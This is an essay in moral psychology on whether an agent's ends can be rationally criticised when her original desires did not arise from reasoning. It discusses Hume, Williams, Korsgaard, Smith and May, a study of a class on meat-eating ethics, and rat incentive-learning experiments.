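# Whether an agent's values can be rationally assessed if its desires did not come from reason

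## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Practical reason is the human capacity to decide what to do by thinking. Most philosophers grant that a person can reason well or badly about how to get what she wants, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether she can also reason well or badly about what to want. The modern form of this dispute goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason's only role is to serve the passions. One line of argument descended from Hume begins with the psychological claim that all motivation rests on desires that no reasoning produced. It concludes that an agent's ends cannot be rationally assessed, and that an agent who fails to act on her values may break no rule of reason.

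Suppose Ana wants to ring her brother on Sunday because she values closeness with him. When Sunday comes, she remembers, her phone works, and she knows that he is at home and would be glad to hear from her. But she watches television instead and goes to bed without ringing him. She cares about him throughout the evening. Many people would say that Ana has been a little irrational, but it is hard to say which standard of reason she has broken.

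Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a similar case in which someone reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. This is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. Ana's story includes what she values and wants, but not what she judges best or intends. Philosophers have proposed separate requirements for those last two attitudes. The instrumental principle requires one to intend the means one believes necessary to an end one intends, and the enkratic requirement is to intend what one believes one ought to do. Neither applies to Ana unless she has an intention or a judgement that the story leaves out.

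### Desires, ends and values

Ana's desire to ring her brother is a derived desire. She has it because she believes that ringing serves something else she wants, and she would presumably lose it if she found out that phone calls push him away. Her desire to be close to him is an original desire, one that an agent does not derive from any further desire. If asked why she wants to be close to him, she may have no further reason to give. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume gives the example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain.

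The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calls derived desires "motivated" and original ones "unmotivated". Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, points out that a derived desire need not be for a means to an end. A desire to have a good time tonight can give rise to a desire to go to the cinema, even though going to the cinema is not strictly a means to the good time but what having it would consist in. Similarly, Ana's Sunday call is probably more a part of closeness than a means to it, and her desire to make the call still counts as derived.

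An end is what an agent wants or aims at for its own sake. Closeness with her brother is one of Ana's ends, but the pleasure of watching television may be another, since she may want it for no further purpose. The contrast between original and derived desires therefore cannot explain how the two differ. The difference is that Ana values her closeness with her brother. To value something is to care about it in a way one endorses, rather than merely being drawn to it. Ana would defend her attachment to her brother if anyone challenged it, but she might not bother to defend watching the programme.

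A person can value something without constantly thinking about it. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, imagines a plumber who is a loving father but is not thinking of his children while he repairs a dripping tap. They are still dear to him. Fehige's rough formula is that something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her. Ana, absorbed in her programme, passes that test with regard to her brother. Fehige also recognises that the formula has difficulties, including the case of a person who is enthusiastic about a thing but unenthusiastic about her own enthusiasm, and so is drawn to the thing without standing behind it.

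### What the charge of irrationality is

A rational constraint is a standard that an attitude or action must meet for the agent not to be irrational. Rational criticism is the charge that an attitude or action breaks such a constraint. This charge is narrower than it may sound, since other criticisms of Ana could be right without her having been irrational. Her brother may feel neglected, in which case her evening did some harm. A friend may think her unkind, and a neighbour who has heard her talk warmly about her brother may find her evening odd.

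Philosophers now commonly distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are, whatever the agent's other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the structural kind with a shopper who intends to buy groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. One can see that these attitudes clash without judging whether she should buy groceries. By contrast, someone who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes. If he is irrational, it is because he has not responded to the strong reasons against the bet.

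Structural criticism typically targets a combination of attitudes, so a critic can make it without deciding which of them is at fault. The encyclopedia's example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. An anarchist and a left-liberal would each reject a different belief, but both can agree that he should not hold the two together. The critic also needs no knowledge of the agent's circumstances or evidence, so a list of Ana's attitudes and a rule that they break are enough to call her structurally irrational. Calling her substantively irrational requires a view about her reasons, for instance that closeness with her brother gave her a much better reason to ring him than the television programme gave her to go on watching.

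Reasons that an agent could not have known about complicate the substantive charge. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella, but she has no idea. There is a decisive reason for her not to eat it, yet she is hardly irrational if she does. Defenders of substantive rationality usually reply that it requires agents to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available. If Ana's brother had had dreadful news that Sunday and nobody had told her, the news would have been a reason for her to ring, but she would not have been irrational for failing to respond to it.

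The division is controversial. Broome and others hold that rationality is only coherence, and that failing to respond to one's reasons is a different kind of fault. Another group tries to explain incoherence as a by-product of failing to respond to reasons. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) distinguish the two and argue that structural rationality cannot be the same thing as responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

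"Reason" is ambiguous too. A reason can justify an action, by counting in favour of it, or explain why the agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. This explains her action but does not justify it as an act of government. In Ana's case, her brother would be glad to hear from her, which counts in favour of ringing him. She may have gone on watching because the last episode broke off at an exciting moment. Tiredness may also help to explain her evening, though it doesn't count in favour of anything and wasn't a consideration on which she acted.

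### Direction of fit

Many modern versions of the argument rely on a contrast between beliefs and desires called direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. If Ana believes that her brother is at home and then sees him walk past her window, she should give up the belief. If she notices that she and her brother have drifted apart, the world does not fit her desire for closeness, but that is no reason to give up the desire. If anything, it is a reason to call him.

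Wallace and Kiesewetter make the same point about intentions. Someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday does not drop the intention when she notices that she has not yet gone. Following the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they compare intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs to sketches of a building that already stands. The terms "mind-to-world" for beliefs and "world-to-mind" for intentions and desires come from John Searle, and philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define them.

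Hume had a cruder form of the idea of direction of fit, though not the term. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, he calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he writes, his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high. Since truth and falsehood consist in the agreement or disagreement of a copy with the thing copied, a passion can be neither true nor false. According to Cullity and Gaut's introduction to their collection *Ethics and Practical Reason* (1997), present-day followers of Hume take over the phrase and reinterpret it as a claim about direction of fit: desires aim at goals, whereas beliefs aim at truth.

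### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument can take an explicit form.

1. Every motivation rests on an original desire.
2. Reasoning does not produce original desires.
3. What reasoning did not produce is not open to rational criticism.
4. So ends are not open to rational criticism.
5. So an agent who fails to act on her values is not irrational on account of those values.

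Steps 1 and 2 are psychological claims, and they correspond roughly to the two claims in the theory of motivation that Sinhababu (2008) defends in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*. His first claim is that nobody acts without a desire, and that action requires no mental state beyond a desire and a belief about means. Step 1 is a little stronger, since it also requires that every derived desire trace back to an original one. His second claim is the desire-in principle, which says that reasoning produces a new desire only if it starts partly from a desire.

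Step 2 follows directly from that principle. If reasoning had given Ana her desire for closeness, it would have started partly from some earlier desire, and she would want closeness because it served that desire. Her desire for closeness would then be derived. So if a desire is original, reasoning did not produce it. One can reject this account of reasoning and still hold that desire helps motivate every action. Sinhababu's example is the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks deliberation can create new underived desires without starting from a desire.

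Standards of criticism enter the argument only at step 3. Sinhababu keeps them out of his psychological theory. He rejects a formulation on which all motivation flows from desires that the agent is "not rationally required to have", because the truth of a theory about what moves people would then depend on what reason requires of them. Step 3 has to connect where a desire came from with whether it can be rationally assessed.

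Hume offers two considerations in support of this. The first is that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, so if reason cannot produce an impulse by itself, it cannot oppose a passion either. The second is that a passion is not a copy of anything and represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the truth, and Hume elsewhere in the *Treatise* defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood. He allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that are not sufficient for the end. Even then, he adds, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. If Ana had skipped the call because she carelessly believed her brother was abroad, a follower of Hume could therefore find fault with her, but only for the belief.

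Step 4 applies this to ends. An end is the object of an original desire, and to criticise an end is to criticise the agent for wanting it. If nobody can be irrational in wanting something for its own sake, then no end is more rational than any other. Step 5 applies the result to Ana. Her attachment to her brother is an end she endorses, but by step 4 she is not rationally required to have it. So, on this argument, she can hardly be irrational in neglecting it. Hume goes this far, writing that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

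The words "on account of those values" restrict step 5, leaving room for other kinds of charge, such as that Ana intended to ring and took no steps to do so. If a person wants an end, rationally believes that some action is the best means to it, and has no inclination to take that means, most modern Humeans would say that she has made a mistake of reason. Hume, as Cullity and Gaut read him, would disagree, because he recognises irrationality only in belief.

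Humeans mostly accept the conclusion about ends, and hold that an individual end is not the sort of thing reason can fault. Instrumentalists accept it by definition, since their doctrine, in Fehige's wording, is that the choice of means can be more or less rational while the ends themselves cannot. Kantians deny it because they think reason ultimately requires everyone to choose according to the moral law. Realists about reasons also deny it, because they think there are facts about what people have reason to do that hold prior to and independently of anyone's deliberation, and that an end can conflict with those facts.

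### Two meanings of "original"

The word "original" may have more than one meaning in the argument. It can mean that a desire rests on no further desire now, as in the definition above. This meaning fits the man who hates pain and can say nothing more about why. It can also mean that a desire came first in the agent's history. Hume means something like this when he writes of instincts "originally implanted in our natures", such as the love of life and kindness to children. (His phrase "original existence" uses the word in a third sense, which concerns neither what a desire rests on nor when it arose.) Pigden notes that even the first meaning is complicated, because the starting point of one stretch of deliberation may be the end point of another.

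A person's desire can easily be original in one sense but not the other. Suppose that Ana, at ten, was friendly to her brother only because her parents praised her for it, and that over the next twenty years she came to want closeness with him for its own sake. Her desire is now original in the sense that it rests on no further desire, but not in the sense of having come first. Step 1 is about what supports her motivation this Sunday, whereas step 2 is about what produced the desire, and the argument may depend on confusing the two.

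## Whether all motivation rests on desires that reasoning did not produce

Step 1 of the argument is that every motivation rests on an original desire, and step 2 is that reasoning does not produce original desires. Hume supports both steps with an imaginary conversation in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

### Hume's regress

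Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. In a second version, he needs his health to do his job, and he wants the job for the money and the money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He argues that if we wanted each thing only for the sake of another, the series of reasons would go on for ever, so something must be "desirable on its own account".

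It is hard to dispute that wherever there is a derived desire, there is also an original one. Suppose Ana wants to ring her brother because the call serves something else she wants. If she wanted that only for the sake of a third thing, and so on without end, nothing would explain why she wanted any of them. Circular desires have the same problem. If she wanted health only for the sake of work, and work only for the sake of health, nothing would explain why she wanted either.

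Hume concludes that reason can never account for ultimate ends, but this does not follow from the regress. The regress shows only that the man has no further purpose in avoiding pain. It leaves open how he came to hate pain, and whether he hates it because he recognises something bad about it. Chains of belief also end. Ana may believe that her brother is at home because his car is outside, and believe that the car is outside because she can see it, with no further belief to cite. Few people would infer that reason had nothing to do with her belief about the car.

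Hume has a separate view about why the questions stop where they do. He writes that people want the last thing in the series because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". He calls reason "cool and disengaged" and says that it is no motive to action. He thinks desires start with taste, roughly the capacity to be pleased or displeased by things. If he is right, step 2 is true, but the regress does not support it. For example, he says that people want virtue for its own sake and infers that it must touch some sentiment. Someone who thinks that people can want to act well simply because they see that they should will accept the premise but reject the inference.

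### Where the desire in every action comes from

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel accepts that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what she is doing. If Ana rings her brother on purpose, she wants to ring him, in the broad sense of "want" that means only having a goal. But the desire need not have come before her reasons. She may have formed it because she saw a reason to ring him, in which case it is a result of her thinking.

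Nagel divides desires into unmotivated ones, which simply come over a person, as hunger does, and motivated ones, which people arrive at "by decision and after deliberation". Nobody disputes that some motivated desires depend on other desires, but Nagel claims that some do not. Michael Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, discusses Nagel's example of a man who realises that his heel is causing the pain in someone else's gouty toe, and then wants to get off the toe. On Nagel's view, seeing that he is hurting someone is enough to give the man this desire, and he need not have had an earlier desire that it serves.

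So far "unmotivated" has meant the same as "original", but the example shows that it can mean something different. The man wants to move his foot to stop the pain. Suppose that he wants to stop the pain for no further purpose. His desire to stop the pain is then original, but if he has it because he saw a reason to stop the pain, it is also motivated in Nagel's sense. An original desire serves no further desire, whereas an unmotivated desire is one that the agent's reasons do not explain. Humeans think that all original desires are unmotivated. Rationalists, who hold that reason can produce motivation by itself, think that some original desires are motivated. May (2013) describes the dispute this way in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, using "ultimate" for "original".

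Nagel can therefore accept step 1, since the man standing on the toe acts on an original desire, as Hume's regress requires. Nagel rejects step 2, and the disagreement is about what can produce an original desire.

### The missing premise

Many Humeans have thought that the nature of action alone shows that all motivation rests on desires that reasoning did not produce. They argue that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal has the direction of fit of a desire, not of a belief, so anyone who is motivated must have a desire. R. Jay Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish translation of a 1990 paper, calls this the teleological argument and agrees that motivation requires a desire. But he points out that to reach Hume's view of reason, one must also assume that the presence of a desire excludes a purely rational explanation of the motivation.

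Wallace examines this assumption through the example of Wotan, who wants to eat and believes there is no food at home. These attitudes justify his desire to buy food, and he has it because of them, so the desire has a rational explanation. But "that Wotan buy food" does not look like something one could infer from premises, so Wallace adds a step. The desire normally comes with a belief that buying food would be good, which Wotan can infer from his beliefs that eating would be good and that he has to buy food to eat. His reasons for this belief are also reasons for the desire, as long as reason requires people to want what they judge desirable. Wallace regards this as a minimal assumption, since people do try to want what they judge desirable and accept criticism when they fail.

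A Humean and a rationalist can explain Wotan's motivation in the same way until they reach his belief that eating is a good thing. The Humean then says that one of Wotan's desires determines this belief, and that no reasons explain the desire. The rationalist thinks that such explanations can end in other ways. A basic evaluative belief might have a rational justification that does not depend on what the person wants. Or a person might infer directly from a fact, such as that an action would relieve someone's pain, that the action would be a good thing to do. To exclude these possibilities, the Humean must also claim that whenever reasoning leads to a desire, the reasoning can be traced back to another desire. Wallace called this the "desire-out, desire-in" principle, and step 2 depends on it.

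The teleological argument does not support the claim that all motivation rests on desires that reasoning did not produce, because a desire produced by pure reasoning would give the agent a goal just as well as any other desire would. Wallace also rejects a popular argument that relies on the rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The rule would exclude the rationalist's inferences from facts to values, but a Humean would need an argument for the rule, and any such argument would already be an argument against rationalism.

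### Sinhababu's defence of the desire-in principle

Sinhababu calls his version of the principle "Desire Out? Desire In!" It covers gaining a desire, losing one, and changes in a desire's strength. If beliefs could create new desires without old ones, he writes, reason could "raise an army of new desires" against the desires it is supposed to serve. He regards the principle as a contingent truth about how desires behave, so unlike a definition, it can be tested against particular cases.

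Sinhababu's defence relies on an account of what desires do. On this account, a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it motivates action. It also causes pleasure when the person comes to think its satisfaction more likely or vividly imagines it, and displeasure when she comes to think its satisfaction less likely or vividly imagines it going unsatisfied. It tends to direct her attention to things she associates with its object, and it becomes more violent when she sees or vividly imagines that object. Humeans can use these effects to detect a desire that nobody has mentioned.

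He applies the account to a counterexample that the American philosopher Stephen Darwall published in 1983. Roberta, a student who grew up comfortably in a small town, is shocked and dismayed by a film about the plight of textile workers in the southern United States. She then decides to spend a few hours a week promoting a boycott of a company that has been illegally trying to destroy its workers' union. Darwall thinks she need not have had any earlier desire that explains this decision. May quotes a later article in which Sinhababu replies that her shock and dismay are evidence that she had such a desire. If Roberta already wanted other people not to suffer, that would explain why seeing them suffer upset her. The vividness of the film would also have strengthened the desire.

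This explains Roberta's feelings well, and a rationalist who thinks her desire came only after her moral belief would have to explain them some other way. But the explanation works only because she has such feelings. Suppose a second student reads a dry report about the same workers, concludes that she ought to help, and starts helping without feeling much. A Humean would have to say that she too had an earlier desire, but would lack the main evidence for it.

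Sinhababu also appeals to simplicity. If a desire and a belief about means can explain every action, we need not suppose that beliefs can also generate desires unaided. May replies that theories with fewer parts have not usually turned out better in psychology, and gives the example of memory, which psychologists now divide into several kinds. He adds that his own view introduces no new kind of mental state, only a transition from belief to desire, and that Humeans already accept a similar transition when an earlier desire is present. Simplicity might decide between two explanations that were otherwise equally good, but the dispute is about whether the Humean explanations are equally good.

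### Reasons and existing motivations

The desire-in principle also affects what reasons people have. In *Internal and External Reasons*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations she already has. He called such reasons internal reasons.

Deliberation is not sound if it rests on a false belief. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass in front of him contains one, but it contains gin mixed with petrol. He wants to drink from the glass but has no reason to, because he would lose that desire if he knew what was in it. Smith adds the reverse case of someone who wants to buy a Picasso and does not realise that the painting in front of him is one. He has a reason to buy the painting even though he does not want to. So people can be wrong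 about what they have reason to do, but in both cases the correction still relies on a desire the person already had.

Imagine Ana has a cousin, Marco, who has no affection for his brother. Nothing he could learn, and no amount of thinking about what he does care about, would make him want to ring his brother. On Williams's account, Marco therefore has no reason to ring. People may find him cold, but they would be wrong to tell him he is ignoring a reason. Ana does have a reason to ring her own brother, because she wants to be close to him and needs only a true belief about phone calls to want to ring him.

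The account has this consequence only if deliberation cannot give Marco a new desire that doesn't depend on those he already has. If the fact that his brother is lonely could lead him, by reasoning alone, to want to ring him, he too would have an internal reason, whatever he had cared about before. May notes that Williams is commonly read as ruling this out because there would then be "no motivation for the agent to deliberate from". May thinks Williams mostly assumes the Humean theory rather than arguing for it.

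The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard attacked this way of thinking in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She distinguishes content scepticism (doubt about whether any principles of reason guide people's choices) from motivational scepticism (doubt about whether reason can move people to act). Humeans often treat motivational scepticism as an independent finding about psychology, and infer from it that reason cannot guide people's choice of ends. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism instead depends on content scepticism.

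Korsgaard agrees that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, but only insofar as that person is rational. Rage, grief, depression or distraction can keep people from responding to a consideration, just as they can keep them from drawing an obvious conclusion. Marco's indifference therefore doesn't show that he has no reason to ring, since he may be failing to respond to one. Whether he has a reason depends on whether a fully rational person in his position would want to ring, and that depends on what reason requires. If reason requires people to relieve loneliness when they easily can, then a fully rational person who believed that a call would do so would want to make it. According to Korsgaard, anyone who denies that reasoning could lead to this desire is really denying that there is such a requirement, and so motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism.

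Wallace finds this too quick. Rationalists claim both that fully rational people would have certain motives and that principles of reasoning explain why they have them. An argument about the nature of motivation might show that no such explanation is possible, and the teleological argument is an attempt to show this. Wallace thinks it fails, but a rationalist has to answer it rather than dismiss it as content scepticism in disguise.

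The desire-in principle raises the same difficulty. If it is true of human beings, Marco cannot reason his way to wanting to ring without starting from some other desire, whatever the principles of reason may be. Korsgaard could reply that Marco then falls short of a principle he cannot follow. Psychology cannot settle whether such a principle could still be a requirement on him. So even if the desire-in principle is true, the conclusion that Marco is beyond criticism depends on a further view about rational requirements.

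### Explaining a desire and motivating it

Smith challenges Nagel and Korsgaard's shared assumption that if reason produces desires, then beliefs must sometimes be motives. Suppose Ana believes that her brother is at home if his car is outside, sees his car outside, and concludes that he is at home. Her first two beliefs rationally explain the third, but nobody would call them her motives for believing it. In ordinary English, a motivated belief is one that a person holds because she wants it to be true, as in wishful thinking. To have a motive is to have a goal, and Ana's beliefs about the car do not give her one.

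The same could hold when a belief gives rise to a desire. The man with his heel on the toe believes that he is hurting someone, and this belief might rationally explain his desire to stop without being his motive for having that desire. His motive for moving his foot is the desire itself. Smith thinks that everyone should therefore agree with Humeans that only desires motivate. The remaining question is whether beliefs can rationally explain desires, and the fact that beliefs are not motives has no bearing on it.

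This distinction weakens an argument for the desire-in principle that Wallace quotes from one of Smith's own earlier papers. Smith argued there that whatever motivates a desire must involve having a goal, and so must itself be a desire. That may well be true, but a rationalist only needs a belief that rationally explains a desire, not one that motivates it.

Smith distinguishes two kinds of rationalist. A belief-rationalist thinks that in a fully rational person certain beliefs produce certain desires by themselves, much as beliefs produce further beliefs. A desire-rationalist thinks that beliefs produce desires only with the help of another desire, but that reason requires people to have certain desires, such as a desire to help satisfy each person's desires. On this view, if the man standing on someone's toe is rational, he already has this desire. When he learns that he is hurting someone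 who wants him to stop, he derives a desire to move his foot in the ordinary way, by seeing that moving it is a means to something he already wants.

A desire-rationalist can accept the whole Humean theory of motivation, including the desire-in principle. On this view, no reasoning produced the man's original desire to promote the satisfaction of other people's desires, yet someone without that desire could be rationally criticised for lacking it. If this view is coherent, step 4 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 without a separate argument that reason cannot require what reasoning does not produce. Smith does not claim that reason requires this desire or any other. He thinks little so far favours either kind of rationalism over the other, and he leaves open the possibility that both are false.

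Marco's case raises a problem for desire-rationalism. Williams and Korsgaard both hold that reason requires something of a person only if good deliberation would lead her to want it. Marco may be calm, healthy and well informed, and still lack the relevant concern for other people. If no reasoning could give it to him, then by this standard reason does not require it of him. A desire-rationalist who wants to criticise him has to give up the standard. Smith considers a case of this kind and says he is not sure whether rationalists should give up the standard or deny that such a case is possible.

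### Moral belief as a source of motivation

May defends a form of belief-rationalism. In his version of Roberta's story, she comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and this belief is among the causes of her helping. Humeans can accept both points, but they have to add an earlier desire. A desire that others not suffer may suit Roberta, but it doesn't suit everyone who acts on a moral belief. May mentions a case of T. M. Scanlon's in which Tim does not want to give a friend some unwelcome news but believes that he ought to. Suppose that Tim gives his friend the news because of this belief. To cover all such cases, May argues, Humeans need something like a desire to do whatever is right. The two sides then explain Roberta's action as follows:

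- **Rationalist:** Roberta believes that helping is right, so she forms an original desire to help, and she helps.
- **Humean:** Roberta has an original desire to do whatever is right and believes that helping is right, so she forms a derived desire to help, and she helps.

May thinks everyday explanations favour the rationalist. When Charlie Crist, as governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison for his alleged behaviour at a 1969 concert, he said he was doing it because he thought it was the right thing to do. Crist mentioned a belief but no desire. May also found over 35 million internet search results for phrases such as "because she thought it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing".

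These figures are weak evidence. About half of the 35 million results come from the phrase "because it was the right thing to do", which mentions neither a belief nor a desire. People also leave out what they expect their listeners to assume. If Ana says that she took an umbrella because it was going to rain, nobody concludes that she had no desire to stay dry. Smith makes a similar point about the gouty toe, where a listener may take the background desire for granted. He concludes that ordinary talk is too unsystematic to support either side. May uses this evidence only to put the burden of proof on Humeans, who want to add a desire that the speaker did not mention.

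The philosopher James Lenman tries to meet that burden. He allows that a belief might cause a desire without an earlier desire, but he thinks the new desire would make no sense, like wanting to put parsley on the moon because one believed there was none there. May replies that believing an action to be right shows what the agent saw in its favour, whereas believing that the moon has no parsley shows no such thing. May is surely right that Roberta is easier to understand than the person with the parsley. But a Humean can explain this too, since most people assume that others care about doing right and hardly anyone assumes they care about parsley on the moon.

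Some people believe that they ought to help and remain unmoved. May also thinks that Roberta differs from them before she sees the film, because she has a disposition to form desires that match her moral beliefs. He denies that this disposition is itself a desire, because it does not give her a goal for her later desires to serve. The two sides therefore agree that Roberta was already different, but disagree about whether the difference was a desire.

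### A class on the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) looked at what students bought for lunch after a class on the ethics of eating meat. In 2017, they studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, while the others covered charitable giving as a control. Students in the meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is unethical, and discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute video with footage of factory farms.

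Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable effect, partly because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but report eating it at about the same rate.

About a week after the class, the researchers sent a questionnaire and received 1,032 usable responses. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the control groups. To measure behaviour, the researchers used 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with their campus dining cards before and after the class. They paid particular attention to purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks.

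| Share of purchases containing meat | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Meat groups, purchases of at least $4.99 | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Control groups, purchases of at least $4.99 | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Meat groups, all purchases | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Control groups, all purchases | 27.9% | 28.7% |

Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a news item on an earlier presentation of the study, adds that there was no evidence of meat-eating going back up during the two months of monitoring. However, a second measure of behaviour showed no effect. Schwitzgebel and colleagues arranged for students to receive $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the students used them. In both groups, 10% of those who did bought something vegetarian or vegan.

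Students were not assigned to groups fully at random. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who led the meat groups were vegetarians. The researchers also did not register their analysis of the dining-card purchases in advance, because they did not know what the data would look like. The drop in meat purchases is still fairly good evidence that the class changed what some students did.

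A rationalist can read this as Roberta's story on a larger scale, in which students came to believe that eating meat was wrong and this belief gave some of them a new desire to avoid it. But a Humean can accept every figure in the study. Many of the students presumably already disliked the thought of animals suffering. The article told them that their lunches contributed to that suffering, and they derived a desire to order something else. If some students cared little about animals, the Humean can cite their desire to do what is right. Smith (1989) attributes a similar reply to philosophers including Philippa Foot and Peter Railton, who hold that moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to do what they believe they should.

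It is also unclear how much of the effect came from reasoning. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they do not know which aspect of the instruction influenced behaviour. The footage cannot explain the whole difference in opinion, since 38% of the students in the meat groups who did not watch the video condemned eating factory-farmed meat, compared with 27% of the control students who did not watch theirs. But the students may have responded to their teachers or one another as well as to the arguments. Agreement ranged from 27% among the students of one teaching assistant to 59% among those of another.

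In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer later assigned 730 students Rachels's article and a group discussion, and showed half of them a video with factory-farm footage. Comparing the two halves can help show what footage adds to an argument, but not whether the argument needed an earlier desire to have any effect.

To find that out, researchers would have to measure what students cared about before the class. Drawing on Sinhababu's account of desire, they could test whether thinking about suffering animals distresses a student, whether animal suffering catches her attention, and whether she already tries to avoid harming animals. They could also ask how much she cares about doing right in general. After a class that used arguments but no footage, they could see which of the students who accepted the conclusion went on to buy less meat. If the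 Humean view is correct, those students should have had a relevant desire beforehand. If students who had shown no sign of such a desire cut down just as much, that would count against the desire-in principle.

A general desire to do what is right would be harder to distinguish from May's disposition, because either could lead a student who believes that eating meat is wrong to choose a lunch without it. But someone with that desire has a goal she can pursue before she forms any particular moral belief. One would expect her to want to find out what is right, to feel uneasy when she is in doubt, and to be pleased when she learns that she has acted well, none of which the disposition requires. A Humean could always say that the desire was too weak to detect, but on Sinhababu's account a desire strong enough to change what someone buys for lunch should have other effects too.

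## Evidence from experiments on how original desires form

Step 2 of the argument, that reasoning does not produce original desires, leaves open what does produce them. Hume gives two answers in *Of the direct passions*, a later section of the *Treatise*. He thinks most desires come from pleasure and pain. A man wants a suit of fine clothes, for example, because its beauty pleases him. Other desires, including hunger, lust and the desire for our friends to be happy, come from an instinct that is "perfectly unaccountable". These desires lead to pleasure but do not arise from it. Ana's wish for her brother to be happy presumably belongs to this group.

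Hume adds that both kinds of desire have the same nature and causes in animals as in humans. If he is right, experiments on animals can help show whether these instincts are really so hard to explain.

### Learning what food is worth

Rats apparently have to learn, at least in part, to want food when they are hungry, even though this desire seems instinctive. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, review experiments in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while hungry. There is similar evidence about thirsty rats and water. In an older study, young rats deprived of food for the first time ate much less than they needed, and learned to eat more over time.

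The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have studied a related effect in rats, called incentive learning. In one experiment of this kind, hungry rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The thirsty rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

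Hunger works the same way. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry do not immediately press less when full, and rats that learned while full do not immediately press more when hungry. They adjust only after eating that food in their new state. Burton and Balleine list similar findings for warmth, sex and foods that have made rats ill.

*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice. Eleven mice drank sugar solution when they were hungrier than they had been in training, and five drank it when they were no hungrier. The mice then had five minutes to work for the solution but received none, so they could not learn its value during the test. The groups were small and the p-values in this set of experiments were around 0.05, so the rat experiments are stronger evidence.

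These animals may have acquired an original desire, or a rat may only ever want pleasure and learn by drinking that sugar solution is a means to it. Burton and Balleine explain the results without assuming that the rat aims at pleasure. On their account, drinking links the taste of the solution to an emotional response, and this link makes the solution something the rat will work for. Pleasure would then help to cause the rat's desire without being what the rat wants.

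Some motivation does not depend on tasting. Habits, which rats acquire through long training, respond directly to changes in hunger or thirst, as do simpler reactions to signals. For example, if thirsty rats learn to associate a signal with a salty drink, that signal can later motivate them when their bodies are short of salt. Hume's talk of instinct fits these cases better, since the rats have had no chance to discover that salt is now worth more to them.

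### A rule for learning from reward

Psychologists often model learning from reward with a simple rule:

new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

The value is how good the animal expects something to be, and the reward is how good it turns out to be. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience changes the value. Suppose a rat has never tasted sugar solution and starts with a value of 0. If each taste gives it a reward of 1 and α is 0.2, the first three tastes have these effects:

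| Taste | Old value | Reward − old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.488 |

Each taste closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the value rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If the fourth taste gave a reward of 0, the value would fall to about 0.39.

This helps explain why thirst alone did not make the rats work harder. Thirst increases the reward a rat would get from drinking, but under the rule the value changes only when the rat drinks.

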